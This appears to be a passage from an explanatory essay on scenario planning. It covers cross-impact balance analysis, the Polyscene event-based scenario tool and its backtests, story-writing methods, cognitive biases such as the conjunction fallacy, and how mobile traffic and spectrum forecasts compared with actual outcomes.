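The opposite outcome in each column receives the same score with the sign reversed. For example, high trust gives +2 to national coverage and –2 to cities-only coverage. In *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, Weimer-Jehle (2009) recommends this standard form, in which the two scores add up to zero. A positive sum in the next table therefore favours high trust, national coverage or strict rules, and a negative sum favours the opposite.

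Take high trust, national coverage and loose rules. Trust receives +1 from national coverage and –2 from loose rules, which makes –1. Low trust therefore has the higher sum, and the combination fails. The same check on all eight gives:

| Trust | Coverage | Rules | Sum for high trust | Sum for national coverage | Sum for strict rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | National | Strict | +3 | +1 | +1 | Consistent |
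| High | National | Loose | –1 | +3 | +1 | Trust and rules fail |
| High | Cities only | Strict | +1 | +1 | –3 | Coverage and rules fail |
| High | Cities only | Loose | –3 | +3 | –3 | Trust and coverage fail |
| Low | National | Strict | +3 | –3 | +3 | Trust and coverage fail |
| Low | National | Loose | –1 | –1 | +3 | Coverage and rules fail |
| Low | Cities only | Strict | +1 | –3 | –1 | Trust and rules fail |
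| Low | Cities only | Loose | –3 | –1 | –1 | Consistent |

Two of the eight combinations are consistent on these scores. In one, people trust the services, the network covers the country and the rules are strict. In the other, people distrust the services, only cities have 6G and the rules are loose. A matrix of trust and coverage alone would have shown four futures, but two of them, high trust with coverage only in cities and low trust with national coverage, are inconsistent under either kind of rules.

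Real applications can shrink the list far more. In an example by Weimer-Jehle with five drivers and three outcomes each, 2 of 243 combinations are consistent. The drivers are people's opinions, and Tom and Ray's opinions go together in both consistent scenarios even though neither person influences the other directly. They are linked through the other people, and someone filling in a matrix could easily have treated their opinions as unrelated.

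The result depends heavily on the scores. If the experts had thought that national coverage has no effect on data rules, its score would be 0 instead of +2. The sum for strict rules in the first combination would then fall from +1 to –1, and the only consistent future left would be the one with low trust, 6G only in cities and loose rules. A single judgement can therefore determine whether a government's scenarios include a good outcome.

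Scoring is also a lot of work, because each driver's effect on every other driver needs its own score. Experts in one ZIRIUS project scored the effects among 19 sustainability criteria, which make 342 directed pairs. The 26 critical drivers of Wireless 2030 would make 650 pairs, or almost 11 hours of judgements at a minute each, so most planners would have to cut the list first.

### What happens to the inconsistent combinations

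Analysts can also work out where an inconsistent combination would lead. They change every driver to its highest-scoring outcome, check the new combination and repeat. This procedure, called succession, always ends in a consistent scenario or a repeating cycle of combinations.

All six inconsistent combinations in the example end in loops. Suppose a country has high trust, national coverage and loose rules. The loose rules destroy trust, and parliament tightens them because the network reaches everyone. People have stopped using the services, so operators retreat to the cities before the strict rules restore trust. With 6G only in cities, parliament loosens the rules again, and renewed trust brings back national coverage. The country is back where it started, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely.

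A planner who reads only the consistent scenarios would miss this future, although it may matter most to a government. The loop also depends on all the drivers changing at once. If parliament tightened the rules before trust collapsed, the country would move straight to the good consistent scenario. As Weimer-Jehle notes, analysts can define the succession rule in different ways, so they should try more than one before relying on the result.

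### Does consistency remove surprises?

Theo Postma and Franz Liebl objected in 2005 that scenario methods requiring consistency leave out the futures most likely to surprise people. Opposing trends often occur together, and these methods exclude futures in which they do.

In the network example, the combination of low trust and national coverage failed both the planner's test for contradictions and cross-impact balance. But a country could easily end up with it. Operators could build the network while people trusted digital services, and the network would remain if a data scandal then destroyed that trust. The scores don't reflect this because they describe only what the drivers push towards now and leave out what has already been built.

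The objection is more serious when scenarios are used to estimate risk. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of the method without probabilities are a problem because a risk estimate may be too high but should not be too low. If each of the six inconsistent network futures had a 5% chance, a planner who prepared only for the two consistent ones would be ignoring futures with a combined 30% chance. The paper proposes letting experts state probabilities for outcomes and for how they depend on each other, which brings the method closer to forecasting.

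Another solution is to keep the consistent scenarios and disturb them. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), which covers 2025 to 2050, varies the scores according to how confident the judgements were and adds shocks. This tests whether a scenario survives when events depart from what the experts assumed. The check is useful, but analysts still start from the scores and have to decide what kinds of shock to include.

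The most thorough reply is to build scenarios from events instead of combining end states. The data scandal is not a contradiction if it happens after the masts go up, because each step makes sense given the one before, even if the outcomes look odd when listed together.

### Building scenarios from events

Polyscene, a program that Abdelwahed and colleagues published in October 2026, automates this approach. An analyst describes the starting situation, the actors and their aims, and a list of possible events, each with the conditions it requires and its effects on the situation. The analyst also sets the maximum number of events in a story. The program then searches the possible sequences of events and returns one for each combination of driver outcomes it can reach within that limit.

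In each sequence, an actor may act only to further its own aims, respond to another actor, or prepare for a later step that does one of these. A chance event must lead an actor to do something. The sequence must also change something the client cares about and end differently from what the client expects.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972. The drivers are whether the oil producers' cartel stays united and whether there is war in the region, so a matrix would have four cells. With a budget of three events, the program reaches two of them. In one story, war breaks out, the main oil importer resupplies its ally, and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. A war with a divided cartel takes four events, which exceeds the budget. The program rejects the last cell, a united cartel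 at peace, because Shell expected it.

This method can also exclude surprising events. If the analyst had forgotten to say that the cartel wanted an embargo, the program would have rejected the embargo story because the cartel would have had no reason to act. The program can't produce an event missing from the list, and the rule about actors' aims makes it hard to represent a government that blunders into a war against its own interests.

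### The tests from a 2021 starting point

Abdelwahed and colleagues tested Polyscene by starting its scenarios from the situation on 1 January 2021 and comparing them with events up to 1 January 2026. Both tests had a limit of five events.

The first test was about wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. Six countries make 15 pairs, and each pair could be at war or not, which gives 32,768 combinations. The program used 65 types of event and returned eight scenarios, in which five of the pairs were at war at least once. Three of those pairs went to war in the period: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran and Ukraine did not, and neither did Russia and the United States. The other ten pairs were at peace in every scenario, and none of them went to war.

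The starting data available to an analyst in 2021 already showed bad relations between seven of the pairs, including all three that went to war. Picking five of those seven at random would include all three about 29% of the time, compared with about 2% when picking five from all the pairs. So the program did somewhat better than a list of countries that were already on bad terms, but only by removing two pairs from it.

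A looser definition of war also made it easier to match events. In the starting data, a pair of countries counted as at war only if news reports showed each side using force at least 280 times in a week. For the comparison with events, an exchange of strikes over a few days was enough, such as the fighting between Iran and the United States from 22 to 24 June 2025.

The scenarios' stories matched events less well than their outcomes did. In the scenario with only an Iranian–American war, Iran attacks first, but in 2025 the United States struck Iran's nuclear sites and Iran retaliated. In the Russian–Ukrainian scenario, Ukraine asks Iran for support, but Iran actually supplied Russia with drones. No scenario had more than two wars, although all three were under way at once in June 2025. The combination of the Russian–Ukrainian and Iranian–American wars appeared only when the budget was raised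 to seven events.

The second test covered shipping routes and the manufacturers that depend on them. Its drivers were whether a route was closed, whether container ships were diverted and whether a manufacturer had to stop production. For each of the four routes, the program found three of the eight possible outcomes.

| Route | Outcomes that occurred | What the scenarios got wrong |
|---|---|---|
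| Suez Canal | Closed with ships diverted (March 2021); open with ships diverted (from December 2023) | The later diversion followed a blockage in the story, but attacks on ships in reality. No scenario included the factory stoppages of January 2024. |
| Panama Canal | Open with some cargo diverted (from January 2024) | The cause was drought, not a blockage. Maersk moved the cargo by rail, which the model lacked. |
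| Baltimore | Closed with ships diverted (spring 2024) | The story added a surge in demand and a surcharge that no source records. |
| Strait of Hormuz | None | None of the three outcomes occurred. |

The most important outcome the scenarios missed was factory stoppages. Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin all halted European plants when parts or materials arrived late. In the model, a stoppage needs a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which is more than the budget of five events. Abdelwahed and colleagues write that a larger budget could produce a stoppage, but their counts for Suez stay at three outcomes with budgets of six and seven, so it would need a budget of at least eight. This is a weakness in how the model counts time, because a late delivery is one event whether it is a day or a month late. A manufacturer using these scenarios in 2021 would have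 been warned about diverted ships but not about stoppages in its own plants.

### Can a model written in 2026 be free of hindsight?

Abdelwahed and colleagues took several precautions. They based the conflict events on a classification from 2002 and the shipping events on research from before 2021. They set the cut-offs for hostility and war using news from 2020, and the program read no data from after the starting date.

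They set the threshold for a closed route using the Suez blockage of March 2021, when the container ship Ever Given ran aground and traffic fell to 24% of normal. They acknowledge that this leaks a known outcome into the test, and they do not count that outcome as a success. That leaves three successes among the other 11 shipping outcomes.

The choice of subjects is harder to correct for. Few analysts choosing four important shipping routes in January 2021 would have included Baltimore with Suez, Panama and Hormuz. Its port became an obvious choice after a ship brought down the Key Bridge in March 2024. Similarly, five of the six countries in the conflict test fought in one of the three wars. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had been at war two months before the starting date, appear only among the pairs used to set the cut-offs. The people who wrote the events, aims and rules also knew what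 had happened, and it is hard to set that knowledge aside when deciding what makes a war possible.

So the tests can show that Polyscene can represent many of the events of 2021–2025, but not that it would have pointed to them in advance. Abdelwahed and colleagues concede something similar by presenting the comparison as an illustration instead of a standalone test. A fair test would be to choose the countries, routes, rules and budget now, publish scenarios that start in January 2027, and compare them with events in 2032.

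## Writing the stories and judging their quality

A cell in a matrix describes only an end state. To turn it into a scenario, planners write a narrative explaining how the present could lead there. The narrative usually includes a starting event, a chain of causes, one or more turning points, the end state and some people whose lives change. Planners then add signposts, which are early observations that would suggest the story is coming true.

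### From a cell to a story

The Oulu scenario "Over-the-top", in which internet companies win over mobile operators' customers, shows how the parts fit together. The table completes the story with invented details.

| Part | Over-the-top | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | An internet company adds free mobile data to its video and shopping subscription. | Invented |
| Causal chain | The company earns back the cost through its customer data, so it can undercut the operators, and people switch. | Workshops, in outline |
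| Turning point | The largest operator needs money for 6G masts and sells the company capacity instead of matching its price. | Invented |
| End state | In 2030–2035 internet companies have the customers, and operators run the networks for them. | Workshops |
| People affected | A family saves on its phone bill but has to share its location. A village whose residents spend little online gets no better coverage. | Invented |
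| Signposts | Wholesale customers provide a growing share of operators' income. The regulator allows companies to bundle free connections with other services. | Invented |

If the operator had matched the price and kept its customers, the story would have ended in the neighbouring cell, MNO6.0, where operators control the whole chain. Writers can look for turning points like this by asking what would have moved the story into another cell. The other events in the story need explaining too. If the internet company gives away connections only because the cell requires it, readers have no reason to believe the story.

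Writers often tell the story through characters, as in the European scenarios for 2010. A day in the life of one person shows consequences that a market description can easily miss, such as a village being worth too little to advertisers, as in the table.

A signpost must distinguish one scenario from the others and appear early enough for the client to act on it. Rising data traffic would be a poor signpost for Over-the-top, because traffic could rise just as much in MNO6.0. Signposts bring some forecasting back into the method, since events can contradict a claim such as "if wholesale income grows, Over-the-top becomes more likely," even if nobody has forecast the scenario itself.

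### Looking beneath the events

*The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) lists 23 techniques for developing scenarios, in eight groups. Causal layered analysis, which the futurist Sohail Inayatullah developed, is useful when a story seems thin, because it makes the writer look for the beliefs behind the events.

The analyst works through four layers. The top one, called the litany, holds the facts and promises that people repeat without questioning. Under it are the systems that produce them, such as laws, markets and technologies. Next come the worldviews that make those systems seem right, and at the bottom are the myths and metaphors that give the other layers their emotional appeal. The analyst then changes something near the bottom and works back up to see what kind of future would follow.

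For Over-the-top, the litany might be "free 6G for everyone". The system behind it is advertising based on personal data, and the worldview is that people are consumers who choose the best deal. The metaphor might be a gift. If the analyst replaces the gift with a public road, the worldview becomes that people are citizens with a right to travel, the system becomes public funding and coverage duties, and the litany becomes something like "every village connected". The result is a different scenario, which crossing two business uncertainties may not have produced.

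*Visions for 6G Futures* (Yrjölä, Ahokangas and Matinmikko-Blue, 2022) applied the method to official 6G plans from five places. At the top layer, the plans had similar targets for speed, coverage and energy use and similar lists of technologies. They differed in what governments wanted the technology for. The table shows some of the lower-layer entries.

| | Systems | Worldviews | Myths and metaphors |
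|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Wireless leadership, national security | Competition, free market | Rights of man, capitalism |
| Europe | Technological sovereignty, UN development goals | Democracy, regional regulation | "European way of life" |
| Japan | Research leadership, global standards | Social harmony | Shintoist society |
| South Korea | Digitalised industry, education, health | Competition, work ethic | Confucianism |
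| China | State sovereignty, leadership in standards | Social stability, GDP growth | Superpower, glorious history |

From this, Yrjölä and colleagues built a joint vision. In it, 6G is a general-purpose technology with one global set of standards, rules for trustworthy AI, and equal attention to social, economic and environmental effects. Citizens drive its development, and the vision's underlying myth is a "healing world".

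The comparison is useful because it shows disagreements among the five governments that don't appear in their technical targets. The bottom layer is much weaker because it reduces a whole country's deepest beliefs to a few words. Another analyst could have chosen different words for Japan than "Shintoist society", and there would be no way to settle who was right. The choice of joint vision also reflects who made it, since one of the three analysts worked for Nokia, which sells network equipment worldwide and would benefit from a single standard.

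The joint vision also has no events, so it is not yet a scenario. Washington wants leadership in wireless and Beijing wants leadership in standards, but the analysts recommend cooperation without describing how the two governments would come to accept it.

### Working backwards from an end state

Backcasting, which Wireless 2030 offered officials for planning towards an ambition, is also a way to look for that story. If networks built to the joint vision's single global standard were to open in 2030, operators would need trials about two years earlier, and South Korea does aim to run a 6G pilot in 2028. Before the trials, manufacturers would need a stable design and would need to know roughly what they will pay to license other companies' patents. Before that, governments would have to accept one another's equipment and security rules. That would be difficult, because the American programme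 that Yrjölä and colleagues describe set out to keep untrusted foreign suppliers out of networks, and China treats standards as a matter of national strength.

A backcast like this can show a ministry which step comes first and who would have to agree to it, which is often more useful to an official than another description of 2030. It doesn't estimate how likely the end state is. Its weakness is that it makes the one route it finds look necessary. Companies might reach a common standard while their governments were still quarrelling, for instance by making equipment that meets several sets of security rules at once.

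### Who writes the scenarios

Experts write most scenarios, at least in computing research. Barnett and colleagues sorted the 59 papers in their 2025 review by how much say participants had. In 3 papers, the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios alone. In 21, they only consulted people, for example by asking them to rank or comment on finished scenarios. In 13, participants could change the scenarios or the result, and in the remaining 22, participants helped create the scenarios or had full control.

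Of the reviewed papers, 34 consulted participants or let them make changes. Experts alone wrote the scenarios in 22 of these, experts and lay people together in 8, lay people alone in 2 and language models in 2. So members of the public who take part often respond to scenarios that others wrote.

The largest group of papers, 22 of the 59, used scenarios to find out what the people affected need and value. One of them mapped public opinion of AI chatbots (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024); Kieslich and Diakopoulos also worked on the review. In another, researchers asked social housing tenants about the security of smart-home devices and let them adapt the scenarios. Researchers worked with marginalised groups in twelve papers. In one of these projects, ovaHimba people in Namibia and Angola walked through their communities together and talked about the technology they would like there.

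Lay writers are included partly for fairness and partly for quality. Tenants who live with a landlord's smart lock know things about it that its designers don't. Their scenarios are weak evidence of how common a problem will be, because participants are few and rarely chosen to represent everyone. A tenant's story can add a driver that the experts left out, but it can't replace the rating step.

#### Language models as writers

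The best-documented test of machine-written scenarios, *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (Kozachek, 2023), is already old. Kozachek collected 1,080 scenarios about Europe from 238 reports by public institutions and shortened each to about a sentence. She then had three OpenAI models write 1,080 scenarios each, on the same 12 topics and with the same time horizons between 2030 and 2050. A group of 42 specialists in foresight and AI judged a sample without knowing who had written each scenario.

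The specialists did worse than chance. On average, a human-made scenario got 11 votes for "human" and 21 for "machine", while a GPT-4 scenario got about 19 votes for "human". This suggests that the judges misjudged how machines write, perhaps because official reports sound mechanical. The result is little evidence about storytelling, because a one-sentence scenario has no room for a causal chain.

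The models also failed to distinguish between years. Asked about ecology in Europe, GPT-3.5 gave the same sentence about renewable hydrogen for 2030, 2040 and 2050. GPT-4 changed only the wording, calling hydrogen "mainstream" in 2030 and "vital" in 2040. This is a serious fault because scenarios are meant to explain how one state of affairs leads to another. Models have improved greatly since 2023, though, and a fair test today would have them write complete narratives and compare how the story develops from one decade to the next.

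Writing a convincing scenario is a different skill from judging how likely it is. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (July 2025) found that the best language models at the time beat the human crowd on questions from a forecasting tournament but did much worse than a group of experts. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, argues that AI should support policymakers' judgement about the future without replacing it, and cites an experiment in which people forecast 23% more accurately with a language model's help. Planners could likewise have a model draft twenty scenarios and leave people to decide which ones matter and why.

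### What makes a scenario good

Planners usually want each scenario to be plausible, consistent, relevant and challenging, and the scenarios in a set to be distinct.

- **Plausible** means that each step could follow from the one before. In Over-the-top, readers must believe that an operator would give up its customers.
- **Consistent** means that the parts don't contradict each other. Over-the-top could not also include a ban on advertising based on personal data, because that data pays for the connections.
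- **Relevant** means that the story bears on a decision the client has to make. Shell's first set in 1971 failed here.
- **Challenging** means that it contradicts something the client takes for granted, as Wack's oil disruption did.
- **Distinct** means that the scenarios differ in ways that would change what the client does. The two Oulu scenarios that share a single story fail this test.

The first and fourth qualities conflict. A future that overturns a client's beliefs will seem implausible to that client, and the easiest way to make it more convincing is to add causes, names and other details. Those additions make the story less probable, but a writer could miss this because none of the five qualities concerns probability.

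### More convincing and less probable

If a scenario has seven independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. With ten such details, the chance falls to about 11%.

The details in a good story make one another more likely, which raises the probability of the whole story. If the first of seven events has an 80% chance and each later event has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the story has a 59% chance. But it can never be more probable than its least probable part, a limit known in probability theory as the conjunction rule.

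Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, and that a causal link makes this error more likely. They told 115 students that Mr F. was one of the men in a health survey in British Columbia, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Of the students, 58% chose the second option, though it includes fewer men. When the researchers changed the second option so that a different man, Mr G., was over 55, and age no longer explained the heart attack, the share fell to 29%.

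They then tested stories about the future. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chances of disasters in 1983. Half were asked about "a massive flood somewhere in North America" that drowned more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2%. The other half were asked about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood, and their average estimate was 3.1%.

The most informative group was 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Each person saw only one version of a question.

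| Event in 1983 | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations completely | 0.14% |
| The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations completely | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% |
| Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

People judged the break in relations more than three times as likely when the scenario included an invasion, although this excluded any break that happened without one.

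Some critics suspect that people misread such questions, taking "suspend relations" to mean "suspend relations without an invasion". The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this can't explain the Istanbul result, because nobody there saw both versions or had a reason to read the short one that way.

A stronger defence is that the forecasters who read about Poland may have been reminded of a route to a crisis that the others had overlooked. Their higher estimate could then be the better one, and the group that saw only the bare question would have been wrong because it failed to imagine how a crisis might come about. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because it shows that the groups disagreed but not which was closer to the truth. The difference matters a great deal to planners, since under the second explanation the story corrected an error.

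Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. Besides the problem of added detail, they argued that a plan's success makes one neat story, while its failure can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. A team that judges by stories will therefore tend to overestimate the chance of success. For a 6G operator, the business case is the neat story, while slow customer uptake, expensive masts, a dispute over spectrum and a data scandal are four separate ways for it to fail.

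### Do scenarios make people more or less confident?

Even if stories push probabilities up, they might still help by making people less sure of one expected future. Schoemaker (1993) tested this with MBA students in *Multiple Scenario Development*. The students chose strategic issues that interested them, forecast figures such as market share or profit margin, and gave a range around each forecast. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges, which means they had become less certain. The study had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges just because they had thought about the questions for longer.

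Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) found the opposite in an experiment with a control group. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Those who used one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than those who used none.

Both studies used students. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) instead studied people who had a stake in the result: haulage company owners, transport executives, government planners and others, all invited by American transport agencies to help choose roads, railways and port projects for the next 30 years.

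A few days before the workshop, each expert recommended for or against each project and said how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one scenario. In the morning, groups worked with their assigned scenarios, divided 100 points among the projects and vetoed the ones that would be wasted in that future. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios and compared results. The experts then answered the original questions again.

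After using a scenario, experts at a state transport department changed 189 of their 343 judgements (55%), but the spread of their confidence stayed about the same. Experts at an ocean port changed 198 of 285 (69%), and their average confidence went from 0.811 to 0.814. Experts became keener on projects that had done well in the scenario they used and less keen on those that had done badly. At the transport department, the share of recommendations in favour of building fell from 80% to 73%. Experts also came to prefer more flexible ways of making some investments.

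These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies needed everyone's advice, but they are still the best evidence of the three for planning. If the scenario a person happens to read changes their advice, a minister who reads only the most exciting of four scenarios will probably form a view of that future without seeing how uncertain the future is.

### When the probabilities add up to 158%

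The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about 20 years scoring political experts' forecasts, reported a more damaging result in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had experts work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and about Japan's economy. For each subject, they gave probabilities to a set of outcomes that covered every possibility, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%.

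Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities for Canada added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average expert's total was 158%, according to a summary of the book on the economics site Econlib (2006). The experts had imagined Quebec leaving, the Maritime provinces staying tied to Ontario, and Alberta moving closer to the United States. Each scenario seemed more likely to them as they added detail, but they did not lower the other probabilities to compensate. They also became less accurate, because they raised their estimates for things that then did not happen.

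Scenarios did the most harm to the experts who had forecast best without them. Tetlock called these experts foxes, people who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions, while hedgehogs explain most things with one big idea. Stubbornness protected the hedgehogs, who dismissed the odd stories. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, adds that the effect was larger for specialists than for other educated people, for stories of change than for stories in which things stay the same, and for more detailed scenarios. Scenario planners typically create all three conditions, since they invite specialists and give them detailed stories of change.

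Dividing each estimate by the total makes the probabilities add up to 100%. For example, a scenario given 30% out of a total of 158% drops to 19%. But this keeps the proportions between the scenarios, which the exercise may have distorted. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to go back to their original estimates, while foxes moved towards the proportions they had formed during the exercise. According to LeCompte, there is limited evidence that accuracy fell, and the drop was largest among foxes.

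### Widening expectations as the purpose

Defenders of scenarios reply that the method is supposed to make neglected futures feel more real. In their view, a story gives managers the push they need to take a break-up or an embargo seriously for the first time. Schoemaker argued explicitly that scenarios seem to use one bias, the pull of a detailed story, to counteract another, overconfidence.

Whether scenarios improve people's judgment depends on what they already expect. Someone who expects a single future probably gains from considering others, and Shell's executives in 1971, whose plan assumed steady growth, are a fair example. But Tetlock's experts, on average, already gave too much probability to change and too little to things staying as they were, so scenarios that made change more vivid made their estimates less accurate.

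His test also has a limit. Canada did not break up, and any exercise that makes people think upheaval is more likely will look bad when no upheaval comes. The same exercise at an oil company in 1972 would have looked very good. Two subjects are too few to show which kind of case is more common.

The reply holds for scenarios that nobody uses as probabilities. An operator can read Over-the-top to see which contracts it would regret if the story came true, and for that the story only needs to be possible. If the operator also wants to know how likely it is to lose its customers to internet companies, it should estimate that separately, before anyone reads the story, and count every route to that outcome. The estimate must be at least as high as the probability of Over-the-top, which is only one of those routes. Anyone who rates the story as more likely than the outcome has been persuaded by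 its details.

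## From stories to traffic forecasts, and how the forecasts fared

Governments also need numbers, because they decide years in advance how much radio spectrum mobile networks may use. Mobile operators compete for spectrum with other users, such as satellite companies and airports, which need it for radar. Countries settle the international rules at World Radiocommunication Conferences, which the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, holds every three or four years. According to ITU's *Assessment of the global mobile broadband deployments and forecasts* (2011), preparations for the 2007 conference began in 2003. ITU members combined market forecasts with technical assumptions to estimate how much spectrum mobile services would need. Work on standards for the new networks continued until 2011, so forecasters in 2005 had to estimate demand on networks that did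 not yet exist.

### From people to megahertz

Forecasters usually divide the population into groups, estimate which services each group will use and for how long, and convert that time into data. They then add up the data, find the busiest hour and calculate how much spectrum the network needs to carry that hour's traffic.

The table does this for a town of 100,000 people in a scenario where most people trust digital services. All the figures are invented. An hour of video uses 1.5 gigabytes (GB), and the data per person includes a small amount for other uses.

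| Group | People | Video per person per day | Data per person per day | Group total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20,000 | 2 hours | 3.5 GB | 70,000 GB |
| Moderate users | 50,000 | 30 minutes | 1 GB | 50,000 GB |
| Light users | 30,000 | None | 0.2 GB | 6,000 GB |
| Whole town | 100,000 | | | 126,000 GB |

If a tenth of the day's traffic falls in the busiest hour, the network must carry 28 gigabits per second. Split evenly among 140 cells (the areas that single radio stations serve), that load is 200 megabits per second per cell. At 2 megabits per second per megahertz of spectrum, each cell needs 100 megahertz.

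Now suppose a data scandal turns half of the heavy users into moderate ones, so the town needs 80 megahertz. If there is no scandal but video becomes sharper, so that an hour uses 3 GB, the town needs 177 megahertz. In this example, a technical detail that few scenario writers would mention changes the amount of spectrum needed far more than a social upheaval does.

The operators could also build 280 cells instead of 140, which would halve the spectrum needed. ITU's *IMT traffic estimates for the years 2020 to 2030* (2015) lists four ways to cope with growing traffic: more spectrum, better radio technology, more and smaller cells, and moving traffic to Wi-Fi. An estimate of the spectrum needed therefore depends on a judgement about how much operators should spend on the other three.

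Real models have more groups and services. The *Mobile traffic forecasts 2010-2020 report* (2011) came from the UMTS Forum, a 3G industry association that brought together operators, equipment makers and regulators. The report works from subscribers to types of device and then to traffic, for the world and for a model Western European country of 50 million people. In the model country, subscriptions rise from 62.6 million in 2010 to 85.4 million in 2020 while daily traffic grows 67-fold, so use per subscription has to grow about 49-fold. The number of people, which forecasters can predict fairly well, hardly affects the result.

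### Starting from income

In 2004 and 2005, Simon Forge, Colin Blackman and Erik Bohlin estimated European demand for mobile services up to 2020 for the European Commission, trying to give social and economic conditions more weight. In *The Need for a Socio-economic Approach in Assessing Spectrum Requirements*, Forge (2005) pointed out that the industry had expected success from WAP, an early form of mobile web, and from Iridium's satellite phones, which cost about 20 times too much, but had treated text messages as a minor extra. He wanted forecasters to begin with what people need and can afford.

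The team started with scenarios and estimated people's disposable income in each one. It then sorted people into types of user, identified their needs, matched those needs to services and calculated the traffic. The three main scenarios were Smooth Development, in which average disposable income in the EU rises by half between 2005 and 2020; Economic Stagnation, in which it falls; and Constant Change, in which prosperity moves from region to region. Two "wild cards", a financial crash and an international disaster, could interrupt any of the three.

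Price matters as well as income. Forge argued that demand rises steeply once a service becomes affordable, and that people use a service without limit if it feels free. In the Philippines, where texting was the cheapest service, some phones were never used for a voice call.

Forge, Blackman and Bohlin (2006) report in *Constructing and using scenarios to forecast demand for future mobile communications services* that ITU committees used parts of the method and its results to prepare for the 2007 conference. ITU later described the team's estimate as "aggressive" and left it out of its 2011 comparison because it covered only Europe and used different units. The forecasts that ITU did compare were mostly too low, so a higher one may have been closer.

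World mobile data traffic grew more than sixfold between 2008 and 2010, despite the financial crash of 2008. It might have grown faster without the crash, but disposable income was clearly not the main driver in those years. Forge's point about services that feel free fits the growth better, since ITU names flat-rate data plans as one cause of it in several countries.

### Three scenarios, one number

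The UMTS Forum also prepared a forecast for the 2007 conference. Its *Magic Mobile Future 2010-2020* (2005) described three scenarios: voice-dominated growth at low prices, balanced growth across many services, and growth driven by data. The Forum judged the balanced scenario the most plausible and calculated traffic only for that one, so spectrum planners received a single forecast instead of a set of scenarios.

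In the forecast, voice was the largest source of traffic in 2012, but according to the UMTS Forum's review, data overtook voice at the end of 2009. That was closer to the data-driven scenario, for which the Forum had made no traffic forecast. In 2011 the Forum gave data more weight but again forecast traffic only for the balanced scenario.

Wireless 2030, by UK government analysts, gives each of its four futures its own figures. This keeps the uncertainty visible, but the figures for connected vehicles are so far apart that a regulator can't easily use them to choose an amount of spectrum. For 2007, ITU calculated spectrum needs for a lower and a higher market estimate, which helps only if the true figure lies between them.

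### Forecasts and outcomes

The table compares the forecasts in exabytes (EB) a month. One exabyte is a billion gigabytes. Most of the outcomes come from the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson (2026), which estimates world traffic every quarter. All the figures except the 2019 measurement leave out fixed wireless access, meaning home broadband delivered over a mobile network. The 2019 measurement comes from Ericsson's *Mobile network traffic Q2 2026* (2026). The ITU figures from 2015 also leave out traffic between machines. Ericsson's forecasts from 2019 and November 2026 appear in IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* (2026).

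| Forecast | Covers | Forecast (EB a month) | Outcome (EB a month) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies ITU collected, 2005 | World, 2010 | Lowest under about 0.05 | About 0.25 | Lowest more than 5 times too low |
| UMTS Forum, 2005 | Model country, 2020 | 0.17 | None; the Forum raised it to 0.38 in 2011 | Probably too low |
| UMTS Forum, 2011 | World, 2020 | 10.6 | Just over 30 by mid-2019 | At least 3 times too low |
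| UMTS Forum, 2011 | World, 2025 | 29 | 146 | 5 times too low |
| ITU, 2015 | World, 2025 | 543 | 146 | Almost 4 times too high |
| Ericsson, 2019 | World, 2025 | 160 | 146 | About 10% too high |
| ITU, 2015 | World, 2030 | 4,394 | Not yet known; Ericsson expects 328 in 2031 | Probably over 10 times too high |
| Ericsson, 2026 | World, 2032 | 373 | Not yet known | |

Forecasters first guessed too low and later too high. Both errors appear in the forecasts for 2025. ITU's was almost 19 times the UMTS Forum's, though the two were made only four years apart.

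If a traffic forecast is too low, operators get too little spectrum and have to build more masts or let their networks slow down. If it is too high, governments may move satellites or radars out of frequencies that mobile networks turn out not to need.

### Too low: smartphones, app stores and video

Nobody in the 2003–2007 round of ITU studies foresaw how smartphones and tablets would turn out. Touch-screen phones arrived around 2007 and made ordinary websites usable on a phone. By 2010 smartphones were only 13% of the handsets in use but generated more than 78% of handset traffic. A typical smartphone used 79 megabytes a month, 24 times as much as a basic phone.

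App stores added to the traffic. Developers produced more than 300,000 mobile apps between 2008 and 2010, most of them designed for always-connected phones. Video made up half of mobile data traffic by 2010. By 2011 some operators were carrying more traffic than some of the 2005 studies had expected for 2020.

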